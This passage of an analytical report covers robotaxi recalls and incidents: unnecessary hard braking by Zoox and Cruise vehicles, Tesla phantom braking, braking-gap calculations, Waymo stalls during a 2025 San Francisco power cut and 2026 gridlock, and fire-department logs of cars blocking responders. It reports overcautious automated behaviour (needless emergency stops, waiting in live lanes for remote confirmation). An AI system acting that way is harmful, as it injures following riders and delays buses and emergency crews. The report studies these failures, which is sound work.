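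Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a third-party copy of the company's report to NHTSA, puts the Zoox vehicle's speed at 7 mph. It also states that the motorcyclist appeared to have scraped hands but declined medical attention and left without exchanging details. Zoox mentioned in the report that its vehicle braked, but did not acknowledge that the braking was unnecessary until the recall filing more than ten months later. Someone reading only the crash report could easily have attributed the crash to the motorcyclist's riding.

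NHTSA then asked Zoox for information about all hard braking above certain thresholds. By the time it closed the case on 31 March 2025, it had concluded that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. One of the four did not have to be reported under the SGO (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025), so the crash reports alone would have missed it.

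### The fix and Zoox's later record

Zoox admitted that in some situations its software "may have reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard". The recall dealt with two situations:

- A cyclist was in or near a crosswalk next to the vehicle, as Claims Journal (2025) reported. The Las Vegas crash involved braking for a cyclist.
- A motorcyclist approached rapidly from behind, as in San Francisco. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025), the agency's letter acknowledging the recall, uses this as one of its two examples.

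Zoox took what it called an "interim containment action" the day after each crash but did not disclose what it had changed. It installed new software on the Highlanders by 30 July 2024 and on its driverless robotaxis by 7 November. It filed the recall of 258 vehicles on 13 March 2025.

Like Cruise, Zoox resisted the idea that it had a defect. It told NHTSA that both situations were unlikely and the resulting harm was minor. It also reported that neither problem had recurred since 28 April 2024 or ever affected a driverless robotaxi. It eventually filed "in light of NHTSA's position". The lack of recurrences is encouraging, but if these situations were as rare as Zoox argued, a small fleet might have gone months without meeting one even without the fix.

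Zoox vehicles appear to have continued braking hard for other reasons. The technology news site TechCrunch reviewed workplace-injury data on Waymo and Zoox test drivers and found at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that the Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026.

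Waymo's test drivers reported similar problems. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that Transdev, a contractor that employs them, recorded 11 injuries in 2025, largely from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event.

These accounts show that hard braking can injure people inside the vehicle without a collision, and a crash database does not include those injuries. The accounts don't contradict Zoox's claim, which concerned only the two situations in the recall. They also don't show how often the braking was unnecessary or how many injuries occurred per mile driven.

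Zoox filed several more recalls in 2025 and 2026. Four of them concerned other faults:

| Recall | What the vehicle could do wrong |
|---|---|
| 25E-029 (May 2025, 270 vehicles) | Predict too confidently that a car creeping out of a driveway would continue into its lane |
| 25E037 (2025) | Fail to detect a person lying right next to it when it was almost stationary |
| 25E090 (2025, 332 vehicles) | Cross lane lines unnecessarily at or near junctions |
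| 26E044 (July 2026, 105 vehicles) | Fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke |

The smoke recall followed an incident in which an empty robotaxi drove into a smoke-covered fire scene and then braked hard while trying to steer away, according to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). The vehicle had recognised the danger too late.

Zoox issued the driveway recall after one of its empty robotaxis collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the fault arose above 40 mph when a car edged out of a driveway and then stopped. The automated driving system could predict with such high confidence that the car would keep going that it planned its own path around that prediction and could not react in time when the car stopped. Expecting bad behaviour from another driver therefore doesn't always make a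 vehicle safer, because the vehicle also needs a path that is safe if the driver doesn't pull out.

### How much room the driver behind needs

A calculation shows why the strength of braking matters so much. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) when the first brakes. The driver behind reacts after 1.2 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared.

The second car travels 18 metres before its driver reacts and another 18.75 metres while braking, 36.75 metres in all. If the first car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it stops in about 16.1 metres. The second car therefore needs a gap of at least 20.7 metres to avoid a collision.

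If the first car brakes at only 3 metres per second squared, it takes 37.5 metres to stop, slightly more than the car behind. The cars still need a gap between them at the start, because the second car gets closer until it has slowed to the same speed as the first. They both reach 7.8 metres per second 2.4 seconds after the first car starts to brake, and by then the gap has shrunk by 4.3 metres.

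| What the first car does | Gap the second car needs |
|---|---|
| Brakes to a stop at 3 m/s² | 4.3 m |
| Brakes to a stop at 5 m/s² | 14.3 m |
| Brakes to a stop at 7 m/s² | 20.7 m |
| Brakes at 7 m/s² for one second, then holds its speed | 9.0 m |

With a gap of 15 metres, the second car would avoid a collision in every case except the full stop at 7 metres per second squared. In that case, it would hit the stationary first car at about 8 metres per second, or 18 mph, unless its driver reacted within about 0.8 seconds.

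Releasing the brakes early may also limit the harm from a false alarm. If the software detects its error after a second and releases the brakes, the car behind needs less than half as much room as it would for a full stop (last row). Uber's action suppression instead delayed braking by a second. Braking at once and releasing early lets the vehicle respond sooner, but leaves some risk of its being hit from behind.

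Both cars start at the same speed in this example, but the Cruise and Zoox investigations were mainly about people approaching faster than the vehicle ahead. If the rear car is travelling at 20 metres per second instead of 15 and the front car holds a steady speed, the rear driver needs a gap of only about 8 metres to slow to match it. If the front car brakes to a stop at 7 metres per second squared, the rear driver needs about 41 metres. Braking in response to a motorcycle approaching fast from behind can therefore turn a close pass into a crash that the rider cannot avoid by braking.

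The calculation leaves out the time brakes take to build up force and the possibility that a rider could steer around the vehicle. It also treats the stop as unnecessary. If there were a pedestrian in front of the first car, an 18 mph impact from behind might well do less harm than hitting the pedestrian.

### Tesla: thousands of complaints, but no crashes

Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving are driver-assistance systems, so the driver can override them. Owners called sudden slowing with nothing in the way "phantom braking". After 354 complaints in nine months, NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 February 2022 into an estimated 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2022).

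NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. By then the investigation covered 695,000 cars. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) on the closure, the agency had received 1,182 complaints directly, and the total was about 25,900 with Tesla's records included. The agency identified no collisions.

Drivers typically complained that the car had lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. That is a deceleration of 1.5 to almost 9 metres per second squared, so some of the braking may have been as hard as a robotaxi's emergency stop. But the cars did not stop completely, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

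If the driver from the previous example had been following one of these cars, the gap would have shrunk by roughly 1 to 13 metres. At 65 mph, a one-second gap is about 29 metres. This fits NHTSA's explanation that the slowing did not reduce the distance to following vehicles enough to cause a collision. A driver following much more closely could still have been in danger, especially in the most abrupt cases.

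Complaints are a poor measure of how often the cars braked unnecessarily. NHTSA noticed that complaints rose around the time of a Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and related media coverage, so publicity probably encouraged owners to report incidents. Some of the data were also consistent with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates to address the problem in February and March 2022. The number of incidents reported to NHTSA later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

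NHTSA closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but stated that closing it did not rule out a defect. About 25,900 complaints and other reports with no crashes did not lead to a recall, while four collisions in Zoox's fleet of 258 vehicles did. In these cases, collisions seem to have mattered much more to NHTSA than the number of false alarms.

A human driver's ability to override the car does not fully explain the difference, because safety drivers were on board in the three Cruise crashes that prompted the investigation and in both Zoox crashes described above. A driver can override a gradual loss of speed on an open highway much more easily than they can recognise and cancel an unnecessary emergency stop in city traffic.

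### Investigations in 2025 and 2026

NHTSA does not appear to have opened another investigation into unnecessary hard braking by robotaxis since the Zoox case. It came closest in June 2025, when it contacted Tesla about videos of the company's robotaxis behaving erratically, a day after the service launched in Austin (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Some had stopped abruptly, while others had sped or swerved into the wrong lane, according to The Car Guide's *U.S. Following Up on Possible Tesla Robotaxi Infractions*.

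Several of the agency's more recent robotaxi cases have been about too little caution:

- In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus while students were getting off.
- It opened another Waymo case after a robotaxi struck a child near an elementary school in January 2026.
- In May 2026 it opened the Avride case. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) on that case describes vehicles changing lanes into other cars and failing to slow for stopped ones, which the agency thought might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness".

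Robotaxis may still be braking unnecessarily, as the test drivers' complaints suggest. Since June 2025, companies no longer have to report some low-damage crashes in which another vehicle hits theirs. Both the Cruise and Zoox investigations began with crash reports filed under the SGO, so fewer reports could mean fewer investigations.

### Fault and contribution

Drivers in the United States generally must leave enough room to stop if the vehicle ahead slows down. Courts and insurers therefore usually presume that the driver behind was at fault in a rear-end collision, although evidence that the front vehicle braked suddenly for no reason can change that.

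By this standard, the riders in the Zoox cases may bear much of the blame. At 7 mph, the Highlander in San Francisco could have stopped in less than a metre. One second after it began to brake, it would have been only about 2.5 metres behind where it would have been at a steady speed. A motorcyclist who needed those 2.5 metres to avoid a collision had left very little margin.

In a defect investigation, NHTSA considers whether a vehicle creates an unreasonable risk. It said the Cruise and Zoox vehicles had "contributed" to crashes, without deciding who was legally at fault. A crash can have more than one contributing cause. In the calculation above, the driver behind is following at a gap of 15 metres, or only one second. The collision would have been avoided if that driver had left a two-second gap of 30 metres, or if the vehicle ahead had braked at 5 metres per second squared instead of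 7.

When the agency asked Zoox for more information in May 2024, it said it considered the risk especially serious for people behind the vehicle, who could not reasonably anticipate the sudden braking or react to it, Shepardson reported. A driver can expect the car ahead to brake for a red light, but is much less likely to predict that it will brake for a cyclist who poses no danger, or because the driver is approaching from behind.

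It makes sense to expect a company to reduce unnecessary hard braking even when the driver behind is legally at fault, because avoiding it doesn't make the robotaxi less safe. Close following and lane-splitting are common enough in cities that designers know their vehicles will encounter them. The NTSB reasoned similarly about Uber and people crossing outside crosswalks. A company might object that this makes it responsible for other people's tailgating, and it would be partly right, since no vehicle can guarantee the safety of someone who follows too closely, and a robotaxi must sometimes brake hard for a real hazard regardless of who is behind.

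### What a recall proves

Once a company has notified NHTSA of a safety defect, even if it disputes the need for a recall, US law forbids it to sell vehicles with that defect or put them into service until it has fixed them. However, Cruise, Zoox and Avride had already replaced the software before they filed. According to Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company finished installing the main fix in April 2026, before the investigation opened, and filed the recall in August.

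The recalls are good evidence that the software could brake unnecessarily in the circumstances described. Zoox acknowledged specific mistakes in two crashes, and Cruise identified ways its software could go wrong, even though both would have preferred not to call the problem a defect. The recalls do not show that either fleet caused more rear-end collisions per mile than human drivers would have. The number of vehicles recalled does not indicate how common the behaviour was, because the companies recalled vehicles for running the affected software, whether or not they had ever braked unnecessarily.

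A recall also doesn't prove that the fix works. NHTSA closed both cases partly based on data from the companies, and did not publish enough of it for others to check. In its school-bus recall, Waymo reported that it had updated all the affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents that NHTSA identified in its investigation happened after that date.

The recall filings from Cruise and Zoox do not show how often the updated software braked too late, or failed to brake, for real hazards. Cruise attributed its improvement to changes in perception, prediction and planning, but did not specify whether its planner now needed stronger evidence before braking.

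## Incident records: robotaxis that stop and do not move on

Stalled robotaxis seldom cause crashes, so outsiders learn about them mostly from company filings, city logs and videos taken by people stuck behind the vehicles, rather than from crash reports like those that led to the Cruise and Zoox recalls.

### How a stall develops

Suppose a robotaxi on a narrow two-way street comes up behind a delivery van that has stopped in its lane.

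1. The software cannot tell whether the van is parked or waiting in a queue. The robotaxi should go round a parked van but wait behind a queueing one.
2. The planner looks for a path. Going round means crossing the centre line, and oncoming drivers may not give way. No path seems safe enough, so the vehicle stops.
3. The vehicle sends a request to remote assistance over the mobile network.
4. An assistant looks at the camera images and confirms that the van is parked, or suggests a path. Normally the robotaxi soon moves on.
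5. If all the assistants are busy, the request joins a queue and the vehicle keeps waiting in the lane.
6. If remote help fails, the company sends a crew to drive or tow the vehicle away. The crew may have to get through the traffic jam that the vehicle has caused.

A lost connection can turn a brief stop into a long one because the vehicle's request for help never arrives. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a vehicle might also receive an assistant's recommendations and reject them all.

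The vehicle could instead pull over before asking for help, but that also requires a safe path, plus a free space at the kerb. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard for where and how a vehicle stops. In his view, a system that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not is arguably "level 3" automation rather than "level 4", because it still depends on a person to take over.

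### One stopped car and many

Stopping is usually a safe response for a single vehicle. A stationary car cannot run anyone over, and waiting a few seconds gives its sensors time to collect better data. On a quiet street, other drivers can see its hazard lights and drive around it.

The same stop is riskier in a busy lane, where drivers may approach quickly or cut into the next lane to get past. Fortune (2025) reported that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some robotaxis stopped in the middle of junctions and forced other cars to swerve around them.

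Stalls become much harder to manage when many cars stop for the same reason. If 800 robotaxis each needed help 1 per cent of the time, an average of eight would need it at once. If their problems were unrelated, 20 assistants would almost always be enough, because more than 20 cars would need help at once only about 0.01 per cent of the time. If a power cut raised each car's chance of needing help to 10 per cent, about 80 would need it at once, four times as many as the assistants could handle.

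Stopped robotaxis can also block each other. Sam Gebler, president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, described lines of robotaxis in which the first car stops and the rest "turn into paperweights" behind it (KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026)). Smith saw robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images of the power cut. He said someone may have to free certain cars before others, which is difficult if the system handles each vehicle separately.

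### Cruise: no crashes, but no published count

NHTSA's investigation into hard braking by Cruise vehicles also covered vehicles that became immobilised. The agency had received reports of vehicles blocking lanes and junctions and becoming "an unexpected obstacle to other road users", according to Axios' *Why GM's self-driving robotaxis are facing a federal probe*. Cruise replied that its vehicles rarely caused traffic problems and that none of these problems had led to a collision.

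When NHTSA closed the case in August 2024, it reported that none of the immobilisations it reviewed had led to a crash or injury. It concluded that the risk depended heavily on where the vehicle had stopped and on whether its hazard lights, which came on automatically, made it easy to see. Drivers have much less time to react to a vehicle stopped just beyond a bend on a fast road, for example, than to one on a straight residential street.

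This finding is reassuring, but its weight is hard to judge because the agency did not publish the number of immobilisations. If it found no crashes among 20, the true crash rate could still plausibly be as high as about 15 per cent, whereas with 2,000 the limit would be about 0.15 per cent. The closing summary also omits how long the vehicles stood still and why they stopped, so it does not support any particular cause.

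Cruise's recall covered only unexpected braking, so it did not require the company to fix the immobilisations. NHTSA's finding about crashes and injuries does not cover delays to buses or other traffic.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Many traffic lights went dark, and robotaxis belonging to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, stopped across the affected area.

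Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns to cross. But sometimes a car would first ask a remote assistant to confirm that it could go. The cars wait until an assistant responds, according to a company filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services in the state (Waymo, 2026). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was much younger.

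Such a check is sensible because a police officer may be directing traffic at a dark junction, as officers did at some that day, and other drivers do not always take turns. The filing does not specify which circumstances trigger a request.

The timeline below combines the company's filing with the city's records, from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

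| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 pm | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins to call cars back because some of its own facilities have lost power; city dispatchers start calling its hotline about blocked streets |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual level, and responses slow down |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park cars or return them to depots |
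| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports |
| The next day | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still off |

Waymo maintained that its cars had no notable trouble at dark signals in the first few hours. But the director of the city's emergency management department told a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the fleet had begun almost immediately, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Both accounts could be partly right, since a few badly placed cars can cause trouble for a city well before the company's figures show a surge.

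A queue can keep growing long after the first requests arrive, and it takes time to clear. Suppose a team can answer 10 requests a minute and usually receives five. If requests rise to 15 a minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting and a new request will take 10 minutes to reach an assistant. Even if requests then fall back to five a minute, the team needs another 20 minutes to clear the backlog. These figures are invented, and Waymo has not published its own, but they show why reports could peak after the company had suspended service.

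Waymo might have limited the backlog by suspending service earlier. At the hearing, its representatives said they had wanted passengers to reach their destinations. They also suggested that the utility's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

### Counting the stops

When regulators first asked how many vehicles had stalled, Waymo declined to answer, citing trade secrets (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). Three weeks later it released the following figures for the affected area between noon and 11 pm:

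- 829 Waymo vehicles operated there for at least part of the time.
- They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a "stoppage event", meaning that the vehicle could not proceed without outside help.
- More than 96 per cent of these stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest manually.

That is an average of almost two stops per vehicle. A summary of the March hearing from the county transportation authority, SFCTA, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this figure appears to count stops rather than vehicles. The summary also reports at least 63 manual retrievals. Some of the retrieved vehicles had parked out of the way of traffic.

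Waymo also reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 long stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one for every four successful crossings. The real ratio must be lower, because the 1,593 include stops caused by congestion, difficult merges and other people's erratic driving. Waymo added that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the vehicle needed help.

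The stops total at least 53 hours, since each lasted two minutes or more. The total could be much higher, because Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its vehicles had obstructed traffic. In seven of the incidents in the city's records, robotaxis blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes, and in others they held up emergency crews.

The city identified 42 incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved more than one robotaxi. The city therefore recorded only about one incident for every 38 stops that Waymo logged. Many of the stops may have disrupted nobody, but SFMTA also warned that its records missed many incidents because staff were busy with the emergency.

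California's new immobilisation reports would also omit most of these stops. The 63 or so that needed manual retrieval might qualify, but the roughly 1,530 after which the car drove on by itself would not.

### What caused the stops, and what Waymo changed

Waymo's account suggests that the software could recognise a dark signal and cross safely in most cases, but an operating rule sometimes made it wait for a person, and there were too few people to respond quickly. Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country, or about one for every 43 vehicles, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The figure does not show how many operators were working that evening.

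Caution about other road users probably caused some of the stops, since Waymo's count included erratic driving, but the company did not publish a breakdown. Lost connections may also have caused some, because the power cut disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). However, Waymo attributed the stops to receiving too many requests, which could not have happened if most of its cars had been cut off.

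Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and staff can now mark an area as having a power cut. A Waymo product director told the hearing that cars in such an area no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark signals (Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). SFCTA reports that Waymo has also introduced a system for prioritising operational problems.

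Removing the check directly addresses the cause Waymo identified, but it also means nobody will catch the car's mistake if, for instance, it overlooks an officer directing traffic. Waymo presumably considers such mistakes rare enough to accept, but it has not published how often its assistants told a car at a dark signal not to go. That figure would show how much safety the check provided.

### Gridlock in the Presidio, July 2026

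On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. Afterwards, dozens of Waymo vehicles became stranded in and around the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Waymo said extreme congestion had disrupted the operations of "several" vehicles.

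More than 30 robotaxis got stuck in the only parking area for the July 4 fireworks show and blocked it for hours (KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026)). A line of them also blocked Edie Road, an important connecting road in the park. One resident reported sitting in traffic for two hours (Popa's *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026)), and some people could not leave the neighbouring Marina District until early the next morning (KALW's *SF Supervisor demanding answers to city traffic gridlock after holiday fireworks show* (2026)).

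Some of the robotaxis ran out of battery and had to be towed. Waymo confirmed this but did not say how many (Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*). A robotaxi's computers, sensors and air conditioning keep drawing power while it is stopped. It is not known whether the cars were already low on charge when they got stuck. A robotaxi with a flat battery cannot move even if an assistant answers immediately, so a tow truck has to get through the jam to reach it.

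Robotaxis were clearly not the only cause of the gridlock. The bridge was closed, and more people had driven in than the city expected. Uber told city supervisors that by 9 pm, 66 per cent of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 mph or less. It blamed Waymo for blocking key roads, but Uber competes with Waymo, and its speed data do not show what slowed the traffic. The president of the city's Board of Supervisors, who wants regulators to consider banning robotaxis during major events, still described them as one part of a "stew of bad things", Barmann reported.

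The best-supported cause is therefore logistical, with too many vehicles in a place with few exits and batteries that ran out. Many people also lost phone service, which could have cut some cars off from remote assistance. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicles, told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications cannot get help, and that a few dozen assistants could not free 100 cars at the same time.

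The evidence of caution about other road users is weaker. According to KQED, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote in a letter to the state's transportation secretary that Waymo vehicles had struggled with the growing numbers of cars and pedestrians even before the fireworks. The letter does not show whether the robotaxis were waiting unnecessarily or had nowhere to go.

Waymo released a count of its stops in December, but for the July gridlock there are only press reports, the mayor's letter and brief company statements. These are not enough to determine how many cars were stuck behind other traffic and how many had stopped by themselves.

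### A smaller stall at a traffic light

Robotaxis also get stuck on ordinary days. In May 2026, a woman posted a video of two Waymo vehicles stopped in front of her at a traffic light. According to Wilson (2026), *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*, she sat through ten green lights before calling 911. The article's headline gives the wait as 50 minutes.

The two figures are a little hard to reconcile, because ten green lights in 50 minutes would mean one every five minutes, which is unusually slow for a traffic light. She may have counted the green lights only up to her call and then gone on waiting. Either way, the wait was much longer than a normal request for confirmation should take.

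The evidence is a press account of one driver's video, which shows that the cars did not move when the light was green but does not establish why. The first car might have been unable to interpret the scene confidently, lost its connection or had a mechanical fault, and the second might have been waiting behind it.

### Is stopping the safer choice?

Waymo defended its cars' behaviour in December by explaining that they wait to avoid crossing a junction when they should not. This argument is reasonable because a collision in a dark junction could kill someone, whereas a car that waits for half a minute only slightly inconveniences other people.

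But waiting does more harm the longer it lasts. As with braking for a doubtful hazard, the right choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A check that assistants answer within seconds does so little harm that it can be justified even if it rarely prevents a dangerous mistake. The harm may be hundreds of times larger if the car blocks a bus for 20 minutes while it waits. A rule that made sense for a small fleet on a normal day can therefore do more harm than good in a city-wide power cut, even if the danger at each junction has not changed.

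Besides stopping in the lane or driving on regardless, a car might creep forward, pull over before a junction or avoid the area. Waymo directed its fleet to pull over and park after it suspended service, which suggests that some cars could have got out of the way earlier. But pulling over is not always possible, and a car that creeps into a junction and then stops may be in a worse position than before.

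At the March hearing, Waymo also cited an 88 per cent reduction in crashes causing serious injury or worse in San Francisco, compared with human drivers. If the figure is right, this benefit is too important to give up to prevent some traffic jams. But the figure does not show that long stops in live lanes contributed to the reduction, and Waymo expects to reduce such stops without making its cars less safe.

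### What happens as fleets grow

If every robotaxi stalls as often as before, doubling the fleet doubles the number of stalls. If 4,000 robotaxis had been in the area affected by the power cut, rather than 829, the same stall rate would have led to about 7,700 long stops and 300 manual retrievals.

The disruption could grow faster than the fleet, because doubling the number of stalled cars on the same streets roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could block each other. The queue for remote assistance also gets longer unless the company hires more assistants or its cars need less help. A company that doubles its fleet has to halve the stall rate per vehicle to keep the total number of stalls constant.

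Expanding to more cities is less of a problem than adding cars to the same streets. Waymo was in 15 US cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). If a power cut affects only one city, assistants who usually help cars elsewhere can help the cars there. A software fault or a failure of the assistance system could still stop cars in all 15 cities at once.

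California's Department of Motor Vehicles can now limit the size of a company's fleet, or where it operates, when public safety requires it (California DMV). San Francisco has asked the state to go further and require emergency plans that companies update as their fleets grow. Some residents want robotaxis off the streets during large events, but Smith, the law professor, considers this acceptable only as a short-term measure. Night cleaners, hospital staff and others still have to travel, he told ABC7 San Francisco (*San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

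## Emergency-service records: robotaxis in the way of responders

A stalled robotaxi usually only delays other road users, but one that blocks a fire engine or an ambulance could lead to a death. First responders (firefighters, police officers and ambulance crews) have described many such encounters in their own reports. Some of the cars had stopped in the way. Others drove into emergency scenes they should have stayed out of, which suggests too little caution.

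### San Francisco's logs, 2022 and 2023

The most detailed early records come from San Francisco, where Cruise and Waymo were both running driverless cars. At first, fire officers reported trouble with these cars on an "Unusual Occurrence" form, a general-purpose memo that their superiors read and commented on. Mission Local (2023) reported that the fire department renamed the reports "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" in June 2023. The new form had fields for the company, the number of cars, their licence plates and how long the company took to respond.

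The San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* file runs from April 2022 to August 2023. Excluding duplicates, the author counts nearly 70 incidents in it, all but three of them in 2023. Figures published at the time are similar. SFist's *SF fire chief fumes over self driving robotaxis blocking first responders* (2023) gave a total of 39 for the year by late June. In *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, the city's fire chief, Nicholson, with Luttropp and colleagues (2023), told state regulators on 7 August that the total had reached about 50. They added that the city had received almost 600 reports of robotaxi incidents of all kinds since driverless service began, and that this was probably a fraction of the real number.

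The file contains nine incidents from April 2023 and 19 from the first three weeks of August. The companies were expanding during those months, but crews were also reporting more of what they saw. In late April a senior officer wrote that many incidents were going unreported and told battalion chiefs to make sure crews filled in the forms.

By a rough classification, a little over half the reports mainly describe a car that had stopped in the way. The rest are mainly about cars that entered a scene, drove at hoses or came close to hitting someone. Many cars did both, driving into a scene and then stopping there.

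| What the car did | Example from the fire department's reports |
|---|---|
| Blocked the route to an emergency | 5 April 2022: a Cruise car stopped beside a rubbish truck, leaving an engine no way through to a fire until the truck's driver ran back and moved it |
| Blocked a fire station | 7 June 2023: a Waymo car stood outside an engine bay for more than eight minutes, and the engine could not answer a medical call |
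| Got in the way of work at the scene | 14 July 2023: a Cruise car stopped outside a burning apartment building, blocking both places where a truck could have raised its ladder |
| Entered a closed area | 21 March 2023: two Cruise cars drove through caution tape, snagged a fallen overhead wire and dragged it for half a block |
| Drove over equipment | 21 August 2023: a Cruise car ran over a hose at a car fire, then blocked a side street for about 45 minutes |

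Some of these incidents could easily have been much worse. The fallen wire in March was dead only because the crew had asked the transit agency to cut the power. The April 2022 fire was a three-alarm fire, meaning it needed crews from many stations, according to SFMTA's *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter* (2023).

### A disputed death

The most serious claim in the file concerns a pedestrian hit by a vehicle at Seventh and Harrison Streets on the night of 14 August 2023. Harrison Street has four one-way lanes. The patient lay in the left two, where a fire engine and a police car were shielding the scene, and two Cruise cars had stopped in the right two. According to the ambulance crew, police officers tried and failed to take manual control of the Cruise cars, and the ambulance could not leave until someone found an officer to move the police car. The patient died 20 to 30 minutes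 after reaching hospital. Both of the crew's reports state that the delay contributed to the poor outcome.

Popular Science's *Self-driving taxis blocked an ambulance and the patient died* reported that Cruise denied the claim. The AI Incident Database keeps a copy of The New York Times' *Driverless Taxis Blocked Ambulance in Fatal Accident, San Francisco Fire Dept. Says* (2023), and its entry now begins with a note that later reports cleared the company of fault.

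The crew's reports are reasonable evidence that two Cruise cars were stopped in lanes the ambulance could have used, but weak evidence that the delay caused the patient's death. Neither report gives the length of the delay, and a note on the form shows that the department was still trying to determine it. The patient already had life-threatening injuries when the ambulance arrived, so nobody could attribute the death to the delay without knowing how long it was.

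### What a responder needs from a car

When a fire engine comes up from behind with its lights and siren on, drivers have to pull over and let it pass. A human driver in California who failed to do so in 2023 faced a $490 fine, according to Nicholson and colleagues. Responders also need cars to do things that ordinary driving seldom requires:

- In a narrow street, an engine and a car may meet head-on. One of them has to reverse, and it should be the car.
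- At a fire, the crew may need the car to leave the block altogether. Ladders slide out of the back of a truck, so a car that stops three metres behind it can make them impossible to remove.
- An officer directing traffic by hand may wave a car through a red light or onto the wrong side of the road.

A robotaxi that stops and waits can still block emergency responders. On 25 April 2023, a Waymo car stopped within ten feet of a ladder truck on a single-lane street. The fire officer used the car's intercom to ask Waymo's operator to move it into a driveway beside it. The operator agreed, but the car did not move, and the truck had to back out and find another route. Two months later, Waymo's support staff told another crew that they could not reverse a car remotely. Cruise's staff did back some cars away from emergency scenes, in one case after eight to ten minutes.

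A rule of stopping for flashing lights can also produce a deadlock. The car stops because it detects the lights. The engine cannot get past, so it stays there with its lights on, and the car still has a reason to wait. On five occasions between June and August 2023, crews or police officers turned off their emergency lights to get a robotaxi moving:

- On 15 June, a Waymo car stopped on a freeway when an engine came up behind it. The crew switched off their lights because a stationary car there was a danger to other traffic.
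- On 24 June, an engine and a Waymo car met in a narrow street. Turning off the lights did not solve the problem, and the engine had to reverse before it could go to an unconscious patient.
- On 6 August, a police officer turned off the lights and moved the police car that was protecting a crash scene, so that a Cruise car could reset and turn away.
- On 11 August, a Cruise car did not respond to the change, and a truck drove over construction cones to get round it.
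- On 21 August, a truck was stuck in its station behind a Cruise car, which eventually drove off after the crew had turned off all the lights.

These reports record what the crews thought was keeping the cars in place, which only the companies' logs could confirm. If the crews were right, responders had to give up one of their own basic protections to satisfy a rule meant to keep them safe.

Remote assistance is slower than a driver who can see an officer's raised hand. Nicholson and colleagues pointed out that an officer controlling a junction cannot safely leave it to discuss one car with a remote adviser. They also reported that Cruise and Waymo had both reviewed sample incidents and found mistakes by their remote advisers. Waymo told the same meeting that it had trained more than 900 of the city's police officers and firefighters. City officials replied that the training did not address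 the problems crews were having.

Responders can sometimes drive the car away themselves if the company lets them. In April 2023, Waymo refused to let a firefighter move a car that was blocking a narrow street. In August, firefighters put another Waymo car into manual mode and moved it out from between a burning car and their engine.

### Cases from 2026

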